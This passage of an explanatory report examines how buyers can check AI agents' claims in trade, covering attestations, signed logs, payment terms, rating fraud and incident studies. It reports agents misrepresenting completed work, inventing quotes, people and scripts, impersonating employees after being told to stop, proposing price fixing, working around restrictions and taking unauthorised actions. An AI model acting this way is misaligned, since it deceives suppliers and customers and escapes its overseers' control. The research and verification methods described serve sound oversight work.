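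Both the judges and the human readers saw only the text of the cards, and nobody hired the agents and checked whether they did what their cards claimed. A freight agent whose quotes are often wrong would pass this screening if its card were modest and well written, because nothing in the text would look suspicious.

### Adding evidence and an expiry date

The screening system treats unsupported accuracy figures as a warning sign. Mittal proposed in June 2026 that cards include accuracy figures along with evidence for them. In one example, an agent that summarises legal clauses advertises a reliability of about 91%. The entry includes the test's name, date and number of cases, and a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than about 8,000 tokens (word fragments). It applies to one version of the model and expires after 30 days.

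A buyer could test an agent's claim about what it can do by sending it tasks with known answers, or rely on an attestation from an independent tester. Other agents' experience would count towards a reputation score. When the provider changed the model, the old evidence would expire and the agent would need new tests.

Mittal's central condition is that faking reliability must cost more than it gains. Let g be the extra income from passing as reliable, h the cost of proving reliability for a provider that has it, and c the additional cost for a provider that has to fake it. The proof separates the two kinds of provider when

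h ≤ g and h + c > g.

Suppose buyers pay a freight agent 2,000 euros a month more if they think it is reliable, and a reliable agent spends 300 euros a month on passing tests. For faking to be unprofitable, an unreliable agent's provider must have to spend at least 1,700 euros a month more than that to pass, perhaps because it would have to pay people to work out the quotes by hand. If the provider can store the right answers in advance, the additional cost is close to zero and the test is worthless.

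As with the workshop, the risk of losing a good reputation adds to the cost of faking. Mittal puts this loss at roughly

δ ÷ (1 − δ) × p × g,

where p is the chance of detection each month and δ is the weight the provider gives to next month's income compared with this month's. With p at 10% and δ at 0.95, the loss is 1.9 times the monthly gain, so faking doesn't pay. For a provider that may well close or change its name within weeks, δ might be 0.5. The loss is then only a tenth of the gain.

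Mittal offers an argument but no measurements. The paper's simulation uses no language models, and Mittal set the providers' reliability in advance at either 55% or 92%. Faking disappears in the simulation exactly when its cost exceeds the gain, but this follows from the assumptions and doesn't show how much it would cost to fake reliability in a real market.

### Who checks the attester?

A buyer who relies on an attestation has to trust the tester, and Mittal suggests several ways to reduce that dependence. The attester should publish its test and a full record of the results so that anyone can repeat the work. Buyers who trust no attester can run their own tests. Attesters can also deposit money that they lose if a repeat test shows that their results were inflated, and buyers can compare an attester's predictions with their own experience.

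A published test of something like freight quotes is easy to repeat, so an attester that invented its results would run a real risk of being caught. But a provider can prepare for a published test. Gray Swan keeps the test questions for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, private so that they stay out of training data. NIST describes agents that solved evaluation tasks by finding information that the test wasn't supposed to give them. An attester could reduce the problem by publishing each set of questions after use and writing new ones for the next round. This is practical in freight because new shipments supply new questions every day.

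Comparing predictions with experience works poorly for a small buyer. Suppose an attester reports that the freight agent is right 95% of the time, but the true figure is 85%. A company with 20 shipments a year would see three errors on average, instead of the one it would expect from the report. If it distrusts the attester after three or more errors, it has only a 60% chance of catching the false report in the first year. The same rule would also lead it to distrust an accurate attester about 8% of the time.

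Mittal concedes that a provider and an attester who collude can profit until buyers have seen enough results, and that a public record doesn't reveal a biased choice of test cases. If the provider pays the attester, the attester has the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat. *TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes anchoring test results on a blockchain, which makes later changes visible but can't ensure that the original test was honest. The equipment maker can best use attestations to choose which two or three freight agents to test itself.

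### When agents pass work to other agents

The freight agent may delegate parts of the job. One agent might read the crate's weight and size from the packing list, another find a carrier and a third fill in the transport documents. If each is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the booking is correct with probability

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.61.

Checks between the steps improve this. In the table, somebody corrects every error that a check catches.

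| Agents in the chain | No checks | Each check catches half the errors | Each check catches 80% of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% | 97% |
| 3 | 61% | 79% | 91% |
| 5 | 44% | 68% | 86% |
| 10 | 20% | 46% | 74% |

The errors may not be independent if the agents run on similar models. If the three agents always failed together, the booking would be right 85% of the time. If no two ever failed together, it would be right only 55% of the time, so 61% is nearer the bottom of the possible range.

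A single check at the end can be as good as one after each step. If an employee compares the finished documents with the packing list and catches 80% of the wrong ones, 92% of bookings end up correct. One late check costs less than three earlier ones, but it has to happen before the truck leaves, and it doesn't show which agent made the mistake.

The equipment maker may not know that a chain of agents is involved. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without revealing how each one does its work, so the freight agent doesn't have to disclose whom it hires. The buyer should therefore test the complete service, because errors by any hidden agent can affect the result. A high score for the freight agent's own model would be weak evidence that the booking will be correct.

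### Reports of finished work

"I have booked the truck" is also a self-report, although it describes the past. Agents usually have better information about what they have done than about what they will be able to do, so such reports ought to be more reliable, but they still need checking.

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, re-checked ten software fixes that an agent on a live platform had announced as complete. They looked for the promised code in the file the agent had named, and four of the ten claims failed this check. The 40% failure rate is very uncertain because the sample is so small (95% confidence interval about 12% to 74%). The researchers also operate the agent themselves.

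The researchers' own breakdown also makes the result look less serious. In two of the four cases, the code was in a different file, and in another it was in a directory that the search had left out. In the fourth, the researchers couldn't reproduce their own verdict because the code does appear in the files they searched. The check found more wrong locations than missing code. A wrong location can still cause trouble, for example if a freight agent books a truck correctly but reports the wrong pick-up point. The researchers also didn't run the code, so even the six claims that passed may describe fixes that don't work.

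*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found a lower figure in a much larger sample, with severe cases of misrepresented success in about 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. The 2% counts only severe cases, so it doesn't include every careless or incomplete report.

How often an agent takes improper shortcuts depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in the December 2026 results. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

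The nearly eighty-fold difference is a good reason to ask which model runs the agent, although cheating in these scenarios isn't the same as filing a false report, and the percentages don't predict how often a freight agent would cheat. An A2A card has no field for the model, and the provider's answer is another self-report.

### Records that the agent can't change

An agent's report is more convincing if somebody else recorded the event. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) proposes proof-carrying messages, in which an agent attaches such records to its claims. A separate service, the signer, keeps a log of the agent's actions that the agent can't edit. Trusted software can run important actions itself and report the results to the signer. The receiving agent checks the attached records and marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the sending agent's own report never counts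 as proven.

Ghosh tested the method on 926 messages, of which 712 contained false claims. The receiver accepted ten of these (1.4%), rejected 626, and let 76 through with a warning that they were unproven. A receiver using plain A2A accepted all 712, since the protocol doesn't check claims. Ghosh designed both the method and the benchmark, so other kinds of false claims might get through more often.

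All ten mistakes involved old evidence. In each case, the software had passed its tests and then failed them after somebody changed it, but the sender cited the earlier pass. A log entry proves only what happened at the time, so the freight agent could similarly present a genuine record of a booking that the carrier has since cancelled.

The method also means that the buyer has to trust whoever runs the signer instead of the agent. If the freight company runs it honestly, the log protects customers from an agent that invents a booking. But a company that wants to deceive its customers could put false entries in the log. The equipment maker benefits most from keeping such a log for its own agent, including the agent's phone calls.

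### Checking the freight agent

The equipment maker should first test the freight agent on past shipments whose prices and delivery times it already knows from recent invoices. If the agent gets 1% of jobs wrong, asking it about 300 shipments gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, by the same formula as for the brackets. A company with only 40 old shipments can't be as sure, because the agent could get all 40 right and still have an error rate as high as 7%.

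The test should include awkward jobs, such as an oversized crate, and a few requests that the agent ought to refuse. A quote for a postcode that doesn't exist would be a clear warning, like the offers GAO's investigators received for parts with made-up numbers. The test questions should look like normal business and arrive among real ones, because a provider that recognises a test can give it special attention.

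The agent may give good quotes but still make bookings badly. When it reports a booking, the buying agent should look up the booking number with the carrier, using contact details from another source. On the day of collection, somebody at the workshop can confirm that the truck has taken the crate. If the service gives an opinion instead, such as a rating of the workshop, there may be no original record to consult, so the buying agent should ask what the rating is based on and check that evidence.

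The company should repeat the test whenever the provider changes the model. The card has a version field, but the provider may not update it, so each week the buying agent should also send 20 cases that the freight agent used to answer correctly. If a new model gets 10% of such cases wrong, the first weekly test has an 88% chance of revealing it.

The buying agent should also save the card or tool description that the company approved and stop using the service if the text changes. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that an MCP server can change its list of tools even during a session. If each question costs five cents, the weekly tests cost about 52 euros a year, much less than one trial bracket.

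## Contract terms that make a false claim costly

Checks don't catch every false claim, and some cost more than they save. Contract terms settle in advance who loses money when a claim nobody caught turns out to be false. In the bracket order so far, the equipment maker loses it, because the workshop has its 20,000 euros before anyone measures a bracket.

### Paying after inspection

Suppose the workshop agrees to wait for its money until an employee has measured the delivery. If the brackets are bad, the company rejects them and pays nothing. It still loses the 10,000 euros that the delay costs, a third of the original 30,000. The break-even rule now gives the probability needed to order as

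10,000 ÷ (8,000 + 10,000) = 56%.

With payment in advance it was 79%. A workshop that says "yes" now has a 65% chance of being capable, so the company can order without a check. It gains about 1,700 euros on average, instead of losing about 5,400 as before.

A trial part raises the gain to about 4,200 euros, because it prevents most of the late deliveries. But a company that buys a trial part and pays in advance already gains 3,500, so the better terms add only 700. If the workshop wants 2,000 euros more for waiting for payment, paying in advance is better on average, but a company that couldn't survive losing 20,000 euros is still better off paying the extra.

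| Terms | Loss if the workshop fails | Probability needed to order | Order unchecked | Order only after a good trial part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in advance | 30,000 | 79% | −5,400 | +3,500 |
| All in advance, with a warranty | 18,000 | 69% | −1,200 | +3,900 |
| 30% in advance, the rest after inspection | 16,000 | 67% | −460 | +4,000 |
| All after inspection | 10,000 | 56% | +1,700 | +4,200 |
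| All after inspection, and 100 of the brackets from the usual supplier | 2,000 | 24% | +3,400 | +3,500 |

The warranty is a written promise to refund the price if the brackets don't match the drawing. The table assumes that the company gets its money back in 60% of failed orders. The warranty has to contain figures, because no measurement could disprove a claim like "high precision". It should state the tolerance, who measures the brackets, how long the buyer has to complain, and the day the three weeks start. A buying agent can draft these terms and check that the workshop's confirmation doesn't replace them with others.

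Staged payments work if each stage depends on evidence. The company might pay 30% with the order, 40% when the first article passes inspection and the rest after sampling the delivery. If the second payment instead falls due when the workshop reports that it is halfway through, the company is relying on another self-report.

The last row of the table assumes that buying 100 brackets from the usual supplier uses up a fifth of the saving and cuts the cost of lateness to 2,000 euros. With this second source, the trial part is worth less than 30 euros, so the company can skip it and save a week.

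A small first order is a tougher test than a trial part because it goes through normal production. A workshop that gets 5% of its brackets wrong will usually pass a one-part trial, but an order of 50 will contain at least one bad bracket 92% of the time. The company then has to wait through a second delivery period for the rest of its parts. A dishonest workshop may also do the small order well to win a large one, so the company shouldn't reward a good first delivery by paying for the next in advance.

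A workshop's response to such terms is also evidence of whether it can do the job. A workshop that knows it can't hold the tolerance has little reason to make 500 brackets that nobody will pay for. Suppose 80% of capable workshops accept payment after inspection, but only 40% of incapable ones do. Acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the workshop is capable from the initial 60% to 75%, compared with 65% for a plain "yes". The incapable workshops that still accept mostly do so because they expect to pass.

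### Who releases the money

Sellers have good reasons to resist these terms. *Methods of Payment*, a US International Trade Administration guide for exporters, describes any sale as a gift until the exporter is paid, and ranks payment 30 to 90 days after delivery among the riskiest options for the seller. Importers also face a risk, since for them "any payment is a donation until the goods are received". The guide warns that exporters who insist on cash in advance may lose sales to competitors, so a buyer with several quotes has some bargaining power.

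Escrow is a compromise that lets the workshop see that the money exists and lets the buyer get it back if the brackets fail inspection. Apart from the fee, the buyer's figures are the same as for payment after inspection. For larger international orders, a bank can issue a letter of credit, which commits it to pay the seller once the seller presents the agreed documents. The bank checks only the documents, so a good forgery could release the money. The buyer can make forgery harder by requiring a measurement report from a laboratory it has chosen.

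Payment systems for AI agents have the same difficulty with physical goods. *TessPay* (2026) proposes locking a buyer's funds until there is cryptographic proof that the seller has done the task. Such a proof can show that a program ran, but somebody still has to measure a physical part such as a bracket. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in commerce between agents, warns that when a third-party agent judges the work and releases the escrow, the buyer has to trust that agent instead of the seller. The seller might bribe the agent or secretly run it.

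The buyer's own agent can also undo the protection. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi et al., 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for 30 days, using three models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Some agents confirmed deals without the required evidence, for example before the delivery date or before inspecting the item. In an escrow arrangement, such a confirmation would release the payment to the seller. Payment should therefore depend on the laboratory's report or the employee's measurements, and the agent should not be able to release it alone.

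Payment terms don't protect the user if the agent orders the wrong thing. *RAILS* (2026) points out that an agent can harm its user even when it makes a valid payment to an honest seller who delivers exactly what the agent asked for. If the equipment maker's agent sends an old drawing and the workshop follows it, the workshop is still entitled to its 20,000 euros.

### A deposit that a liar loses

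A seller can also back a claim with its own money. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation called TruthMarketTwin, in which GPT-4o ran ten sellers and ten buyers for ten rounds. A good item cost 4 dollars to make, sold for 8 and was worth 12 to the buyer. A poor one cost 2, sold for 3 and was worth 4. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying. An honest sale of a good item earned the seller 4 dollars, but selling a poor item as good earned 6 and left the buyer 4 dollars worse off.

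In one version, buyers could only rate sellers. In the other, sellers could also attach an 8-dollar deposit to a claim, and a deceived buyer could pay 1 dollar to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. If buyers challenge a share p of such lies, a lie earns 6 − 8p on average. That is less than the 4 dollars from an honest sale when

p > (6 − 4) ÷ 8 = 25%.

Lei and colleagues derive the same threshold, but it applies to a single item. Each seller had 18 dollars a round for production, enough for nine poor items or four good ones. Selling nine poor items as good earns 9 × (6 − 8p) dollars, where p is the share of lies that buyers challenge, and four honest sales earn 16 dollars. Over a whole round, honest selling therefore earns more only when buyers challenge more than 53% of lies.

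| Average of five runs | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Buyers' utility | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |

The share of sales that involved a lie fell from 13% to 3%, and honest trade grew enough to make both sides better off. But sellers still earned 84 dollars from the 14 misrepresented sales, the full 6 dollars each, so the totals include no lost deposits. Sellers probably lied about items without a deposit, which was safe because everything on offer sold. Optional deposits protect buyers much better if buyers refuse claims made without one.

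Deposits did little when sellers read a message about a price war. There were 8.0 misrepresented sales with deposits and 9.8 with ratings alone, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. When the message was about higher platform fees or urgent debts, deposits kept misrepresented sales to 0.0 and 1.0 respectively. Lei and colleagues suggest that thin margins make honesty less attractive. Their threshold doesn't predict this, because the price cancels out of it. The platform also fixed all prices, so no seller could actually cut them.

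The direction of the deposit's effect is plausible, but its size clearly depends on the details of the simulation. Sellers could message each other in the runs with these warnings but not in the main experiment. When they could, sellers made only 7 to 10 misrepresented sales under ratings alone, fewer than with deposits in the main experiment.

GPT-4o is also an old model, so its behavior is weak evidence of how often a newer model would lie as a seller. Ratings didn't affect sales in this market, so a seller that cared only about profit would have lied every time, but GPT-4o seldom lied. When Wang and colleagues told five newer models to exploit other traders, the share of their agreed sales that went through even though the item was missing or its condition was overstated rose from 15% to 33%, and GPT-5.4 reached 56%.

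### Ratings and how sellers abuse them

Sellers who make false claims are supposed to get bad ratings and lose future sales. Lei and colleagues tested five known weaknesses of rating systems by asking sellers what they would do. All of them said they would sell poor goods in the last round, when a bad rating no longer matters. In 63% of answers, sellers with bad ratings said they would start again under a new identity, and in 43% sellers said they would cheat at the start, before buyers knew them. Fewer answers favored building up a reputation with cheap sales and exploiting it later (23%), or cheating before recent ratings became visible (16%). The questions offered only two answers and described the dishonest one as profitable, so the percentages may be too high. But sellers did reset their identities about 11 times per run.

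A buying agent also has to check whether the ratings come from customers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system of public blockchain registries where AI agents list themselves and others rate them. Of the roughly 155,000 ratings they collected from three blockchains up to mid-May 2026, about 99% came with no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The only built-in protection is a rule that owners can't rate their own agents, and an owner can get around it by opening another account.

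Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' accounts first got their money and flagged 59 to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as part of coordinated groups. Unrelated people can share a funding source, so some flagged reviewers may not have coordinated. Removing the flagged reviews left 78% of rated agents on one blockchain and 87% on another with no ratings.

The median agent needed one extra perfect rating to pass 90 out of 100, at a cost of less than six cents. Even a longer record gives little protection. If n ratings average m, the number of perfect ratings needed to reach 90 is

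n × (90 − m) ÷ (100 − 90).

An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 needs ten more, which cost under three cents in total on the cheapest blockchain. A buying agent should count only ratings from accounts that can be shown to have paid for the service, and give more weight to ratings from larger purchases. Using the median also stops one extreme rating from moving the score.

Genuine complaints can support a better penalty. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI merchants write product listings in competition with each other. Even with an instruction to be honest, the merchants invented 63 to 80% of the features they added. The researchers then designed a rule that lowers a seller's rating by

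c × (1 + λ × rating) × (complaint rate − tolerated rate),

or by nothing if complaints stay below the tolerated rate. That allowance covers the mistaken complaints that every seller gets. Honest sellers kept all their sales, while simpler penalties cost them 4 to 11%. The factor λ makes the penalty steeper for highly rated sellers, because buyers scrutinise them less.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became much more honest only when software reminded them, after each fall in their rating, to reconsider what might have caused it. Yang and colleagues tested four models that are now old, and newer ones may work out the cause without a reminder. Still, a buyer shouldn't assume that a penalty clause will make a supplier's sales agent more careful. Withholding payment limits the buyer's loss even if the sales agent ignores it.

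### When the buyer can't judge the work

A repair firm may say that a milling machine needs a new spindle when a new belt would do, and the owner may never find out. Economists call such services credence goods. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played four experts and four customers in markets of this kind. Each customer had either a small or a big problem, with equal probability. A thorough treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while a cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small one. A solution was worth 10 to the customer. Customers could also stay out of the market and receive 1.6.

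In single-round markets with no rules, customers avoided almost all experts. A liability rule that required experts to solve the problem brought every customer into the market. Many experts still charged for the thorough treatment after giving the cheap one, but that only moved money from customers to experts.

Verifiability means that customers can see which treatment they received, so the expert can't charge for the other. It helps only customers who work out whether the prices make one treatment more profitable for the expert. Experts told to maximise their own payoff charged on average 5 for the cheap treatment and 9 for the thorough one. They earned 3 either way, so they had no reason to choose the wrong one, yet no customer came. Experts without a stated goal charged 4 and 7, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and every customer came. The customers seem to have looked mainly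 at how low the prices were.

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without the liability rule and compared them with an experiment on people that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011. Reputation here means that customers could recognise an expert they had used before. The table shows the eight participants' total income per round, out of a possible 24.

| Rule | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff |
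|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3 | 14.6 | 15.2 |
| Reputation | 14.4 | 20.2 | 9.8 |
| Verifiability | 16.6 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| Both | 18.0 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

Human experts without customers also received 1.6, so results can only be compared fairly within a column. Verifiability helped people, but on its own it made both kinds of agent market worse. Reputation helped one kind of agent market and hurt the other. With both rules in place, human experts gave the cheap treatment for 36% of big problems, while both kinds of AI expert gave it for at least 99%. The AI experts' customers kept coming back as long as prices were low.

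Instructing the experts to care about fairness or everyone's total income removed most of this under-treatment, but a buyer can't write the other side's instructions. The buyer can pay for a working machine instead of a list of repairs, which is close to the liability rule. It can also have its agent estimate what the repair firm earns on each option before taking the firm's advice. These results come from one model, and Erlei and Meub didn't test liability over repeated rounds.

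### Losses that terms don't cover

Inspection before payment catches only defects that are detectable on delivery. A bracket made of the wrong alloy may have the right dimensions and still crack a year later. The buyer can hold back part of the price, say 2,000 euros for six months, but few suppliers will wait long enough for slow corrosion or fatigue to show.

A warranty is worth nothing if the workshop has gone bankrupt or closed, and little if the workshop is abroad and enforcing the warranty costs too much. If a lawsuit abroad costs 8,000 euros and has an even chance of recovering the 20,000, the claim is worth 2,000 on average, and a dishonest supplier can work that out too. Withholding payment protects the buyer without depending on a foreign court or the supplier's survival.

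If a bracket breaks and a machine injures its operator, the injury can cost far more than the 20,000 euros refunded for the order. The supplier may have insurance, but the insurer has to confirm that. Generous payment terms therefore don't justify skipping the tests on parts that could hurt someone.

Strict terms can also exclude good suppliers. A small workshop may be able to make the brackets but unable to buy aluminium and pay wages for five weeks before it is paid. Lei and colleagues note that honest sellers gain less if their deposits come out of the money they need for production. With their figures, the gain disappears. One good item and its deposit would tie up 12 of a seller's 18 dollars, leaving 6 for three poor items. Sold honestly, these four items earn 7 dollars, while spending all 18 dollars on nine poor items and selling them honestly earns 9. A buyer that demands large deposits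 may therefore end up with the richest suppliers instead of the most capable ones. The equipment maker can avoid some of this by buying the aluminium itself, so that the workshop finances only its labour.

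## What the agent itself says and promises to outsiders

The workshop also takes a risk by relying on the equipment maker. It may buy aluminium and keep a machine free because the equipment maker's AI agent has written that the drawing is final and that the company will pay after inspection. The company's customers plan around the delivery dates the agent gives them, and officials act on what it writes in an application. To these outsiders, the agent's emails are self-reports, and few of them can tell whether the agent knew enough to make those statements or had permission to make them.

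### Invented facts

The shop agent in *Project Vend*, which for a time directed customers' payments to an account that didn't exist, also made promises that software can't keep. Anthropic reports that on 1 April 2025 the agent said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The day before, it had invented a conversation with "Sarah" at Andon Labs. When a real employee of the firm objected that nobody by that name worked there, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service, a reaction that could lose an honest supplier a customer.

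Employees then pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes. The agent tried many times to email Anthropic's security team, although its email tool couldn't send real emails. Its notes then recorded a meeting with the team that never took place. Its instructions had described it as "a digital agent" and assigned the physical work to people, so telling an agent what it is doesn't guarantee that it will describe itself correctly. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

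Asking an agent for details won't necessarily expose a false claim, because the agent may invent the details too. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart for a person to approve. An employee who doubted this asked for the script's name and inputs, and the agent supplied a name and five input fields. When the employee threatened to shut it down, the agent offered to stop using the script but never admitted that the script didn't exist. Another agent, running on the small model gpt-oss-20b, told a customer that a pricing team reviewed every change. When asked who was on the team, it reasoned that it should not fabricate real names, then gave four invented full names.

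In practically all the deception Andon Labs had seen from its agents, the agent made something up to please a customer. More routine false statements, such as a wrong status for a special order, usually happened because the agent had lost the information from its context window or hadn't used a tool to check.

The second phase of *Project Vend* dealt mainly with these routine errors. The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and Anthropic gave it a database of customers, orders and deliveries. It could also see what each item in stock had cost and collect payment before ordering. Weeks in which the shop lost money largely disappeared. Because the models and the tools changed together, nobody can say how much each contributed. But Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

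### A false name

According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent that ran the café in Stockholm wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

The agent may well have been right about the officials. An agent that needs a quick answer therefore has a motive to hide what it is, even after a reprimand. The name on an email also shows the department whom to phone with a question and who is responsible for the statements in the application. Here, that person may have known nothing about those statements.

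### Lies to suppliers and broken truces

In July 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines in Vending-Bench Arena, the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers and broke 11 truces with rival agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. Breaking a truce over prices is a lesser concern because customers then pay less. The invented quotes are more serious for anyone who sells to an AI agent.

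Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed splitting up products or setting minimum prices. Across the six runs, it refunded its customers only $8.54 in total. GPT-5.6 Sol gave back $655 and won anyway. Opus 5 decided in one of the runs that it could save money and tokens by leaving customers' emails unanswered, since it saw no clear penalty for doing so.

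Opus 5 scored $11,182 for running a machine on its own, according to the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. TechRepublic and Vending Times both mistakenly give that figure as its average balance in this contest.

The instructions explain part of this behaviour, because the agents had nothing to gain by being honest. In the single-machine version, the prompt told the agent that it would be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In the Arena, the goal was to make more money than the other models. The agents could report problems to a management address, but it always sent the same automatic reply and nobody intervened.

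An agent can pursue a profit target without lying. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra earned an average of $15,515 on its own vending machine, the highest of any model at the time, and never lied. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it probably misses some lies.

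The three newer models in the title all lied to suppliers by this standard. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00, a price it had asked for but not received. The new supplier matched it. In another run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's price list. GPT-6 Sol sold stock that it had promised to withdraw.

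Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 did improve on its predecessor, Opus 5, in one respect. Opus 5 had suggested or entered into a price-fixing deal in each of its six Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that refuses to fix prices will also be honest with suppliers, and has to test the two separately.

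It is uncertain how far any of this applies to real suppliers. According to Vending Times, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said it is unclear whether the models know they are in an experiment. A later model, Claude Fable 5.2, clearly did. It remembered details from the paper about the test and took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap, according to Andon Labs' account in a Chinese video report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). An agent may lie more readily when it thinks that nobody real will read its emails. This is still a risk for a real workshop, because an agent can wrongly believe it is in a simulation. In the four incidents covered by Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told in their instructions that they were in a simulation.

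### Acts that nobody authorised

In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A spending limit would not have stopped the tip, because sending one costs nothing.

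A comparable message from one of Andon Labs' vending agents did no harm because Andon Labs had a person review it before it went out, and the reviewer rejected it. A customer who pretended to have a budget of $1 million had asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing the university's research and described the vending business as "a B2B services company".

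Luck played a larger part in catching mistakes in the second phase of *Project Vend*. Anthropic says that after a report of shoplifting, the agent offered a staff member a job as security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. The agent and its AI "CEO" were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January, which a 1958 US law prohibits. Both times, a colleague who happened to be reading along told the agents about the problem.

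### Promises built on overconfidence

Some promises fail because the agent never checks whether anyone can keep them. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report*, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a "happy hour" during which it agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It later estimated that it had promised goods costing about $493,000 in return for $40 of revenue, with about $1,000 in the bank. It cancelled the orders after asking Andon Labs for advice.

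A more ordinary promise fails because the agent misjudges whether it can do the task. The 2026 study in which a Gemini model expected to succeed 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time also compared estimates made before, during and after a task. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate likely successes from likely failures better than reviews afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. This is mildly encouraging, because an agent has to make promises before the work starts, but the agents were overconfident at every stage.

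Barkan and colleagues (2025) found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks. A customer who asks halfway through an order may therefore get a worse forecast than at the start. Only some models corrected their estimates after seeing their own failures, so a company can't count on its agent to learn from a late delivery.

Suppose a customer offers the equipment maker 2,500 euros extra for a guaranteed delivery date, with a penalty of 10,000 euros if the machine is late. The promise is worth making on average if the chance of keeping it is above

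10,000 ÷ (2,500 + 10,000) = 80%.

The agent puts the chance of keeping the promise at 90%, expects to gain 0.9 × 2,500 − 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,250 euros, and accepts. If the company has kept only 65% of the promises that its agent rated at 90%, the same calculation with 65% gives an average loss of 1,875 euros (0.65 × 2,500 − 0.35 × 10,000 = −1,875).

The number is often wrong because a promise depends on several things at once. If the brackets, the freight and the assembly each have a 90% chance of being on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all three are on time is only 73%. An agent that checks each supplier's confirmation separately may miss this combined risk.

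The company's own records are a better basis for a date. If 12 of the last 20 similar machines were ready within six weeks and 18 within eight, the agent should promise eight weeks, even if six seems likely. It may lose some customers to a competitor that promises six, but it will meet its promised date about 90% of the time instead of 60%.

### From the mandate to the log

The equipment maker should start with a written mandate, which might let the agent place orders of up to 500 euros each, and 2,000 euros a month in total, with listed suppliers. The monthly limit stops an agent from splitting a large purchase or repeating a small one. The café's agent once placed ten orders with the same supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. The mandate also has to cover actions that have no price, such as promising a date, offering someone a job or filling in an official form. The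 company's payment, email and browser software should enforce these limits, because an agent may ignore instructions. The café's agent kept using colleagues' names after it was told directly to stop.

An employee must approve anything above the limits, such as the 20,000-euro bracket order. For promises, the threshold should depend on the cost of keeping them, because the payment received can be a misleading guide to that cost. PYMNTS reports that the café's agent sold a customer 300 coffees in advance for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. Both may have been good deals, but the baristas had to honour them long after the money arrived.

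The next step is to separate drafts from messages that bind the company. The agent can write enquiries freely if it states in each one that only a numbered purchase order counts as an order. The order system issues a number after checking the mandate and, where necessary, the approval. Whether the statement protects the company if its agent promises something anyway is a legal question, but the workshop at least knows to wait for a numbered order before it buys aluminium.

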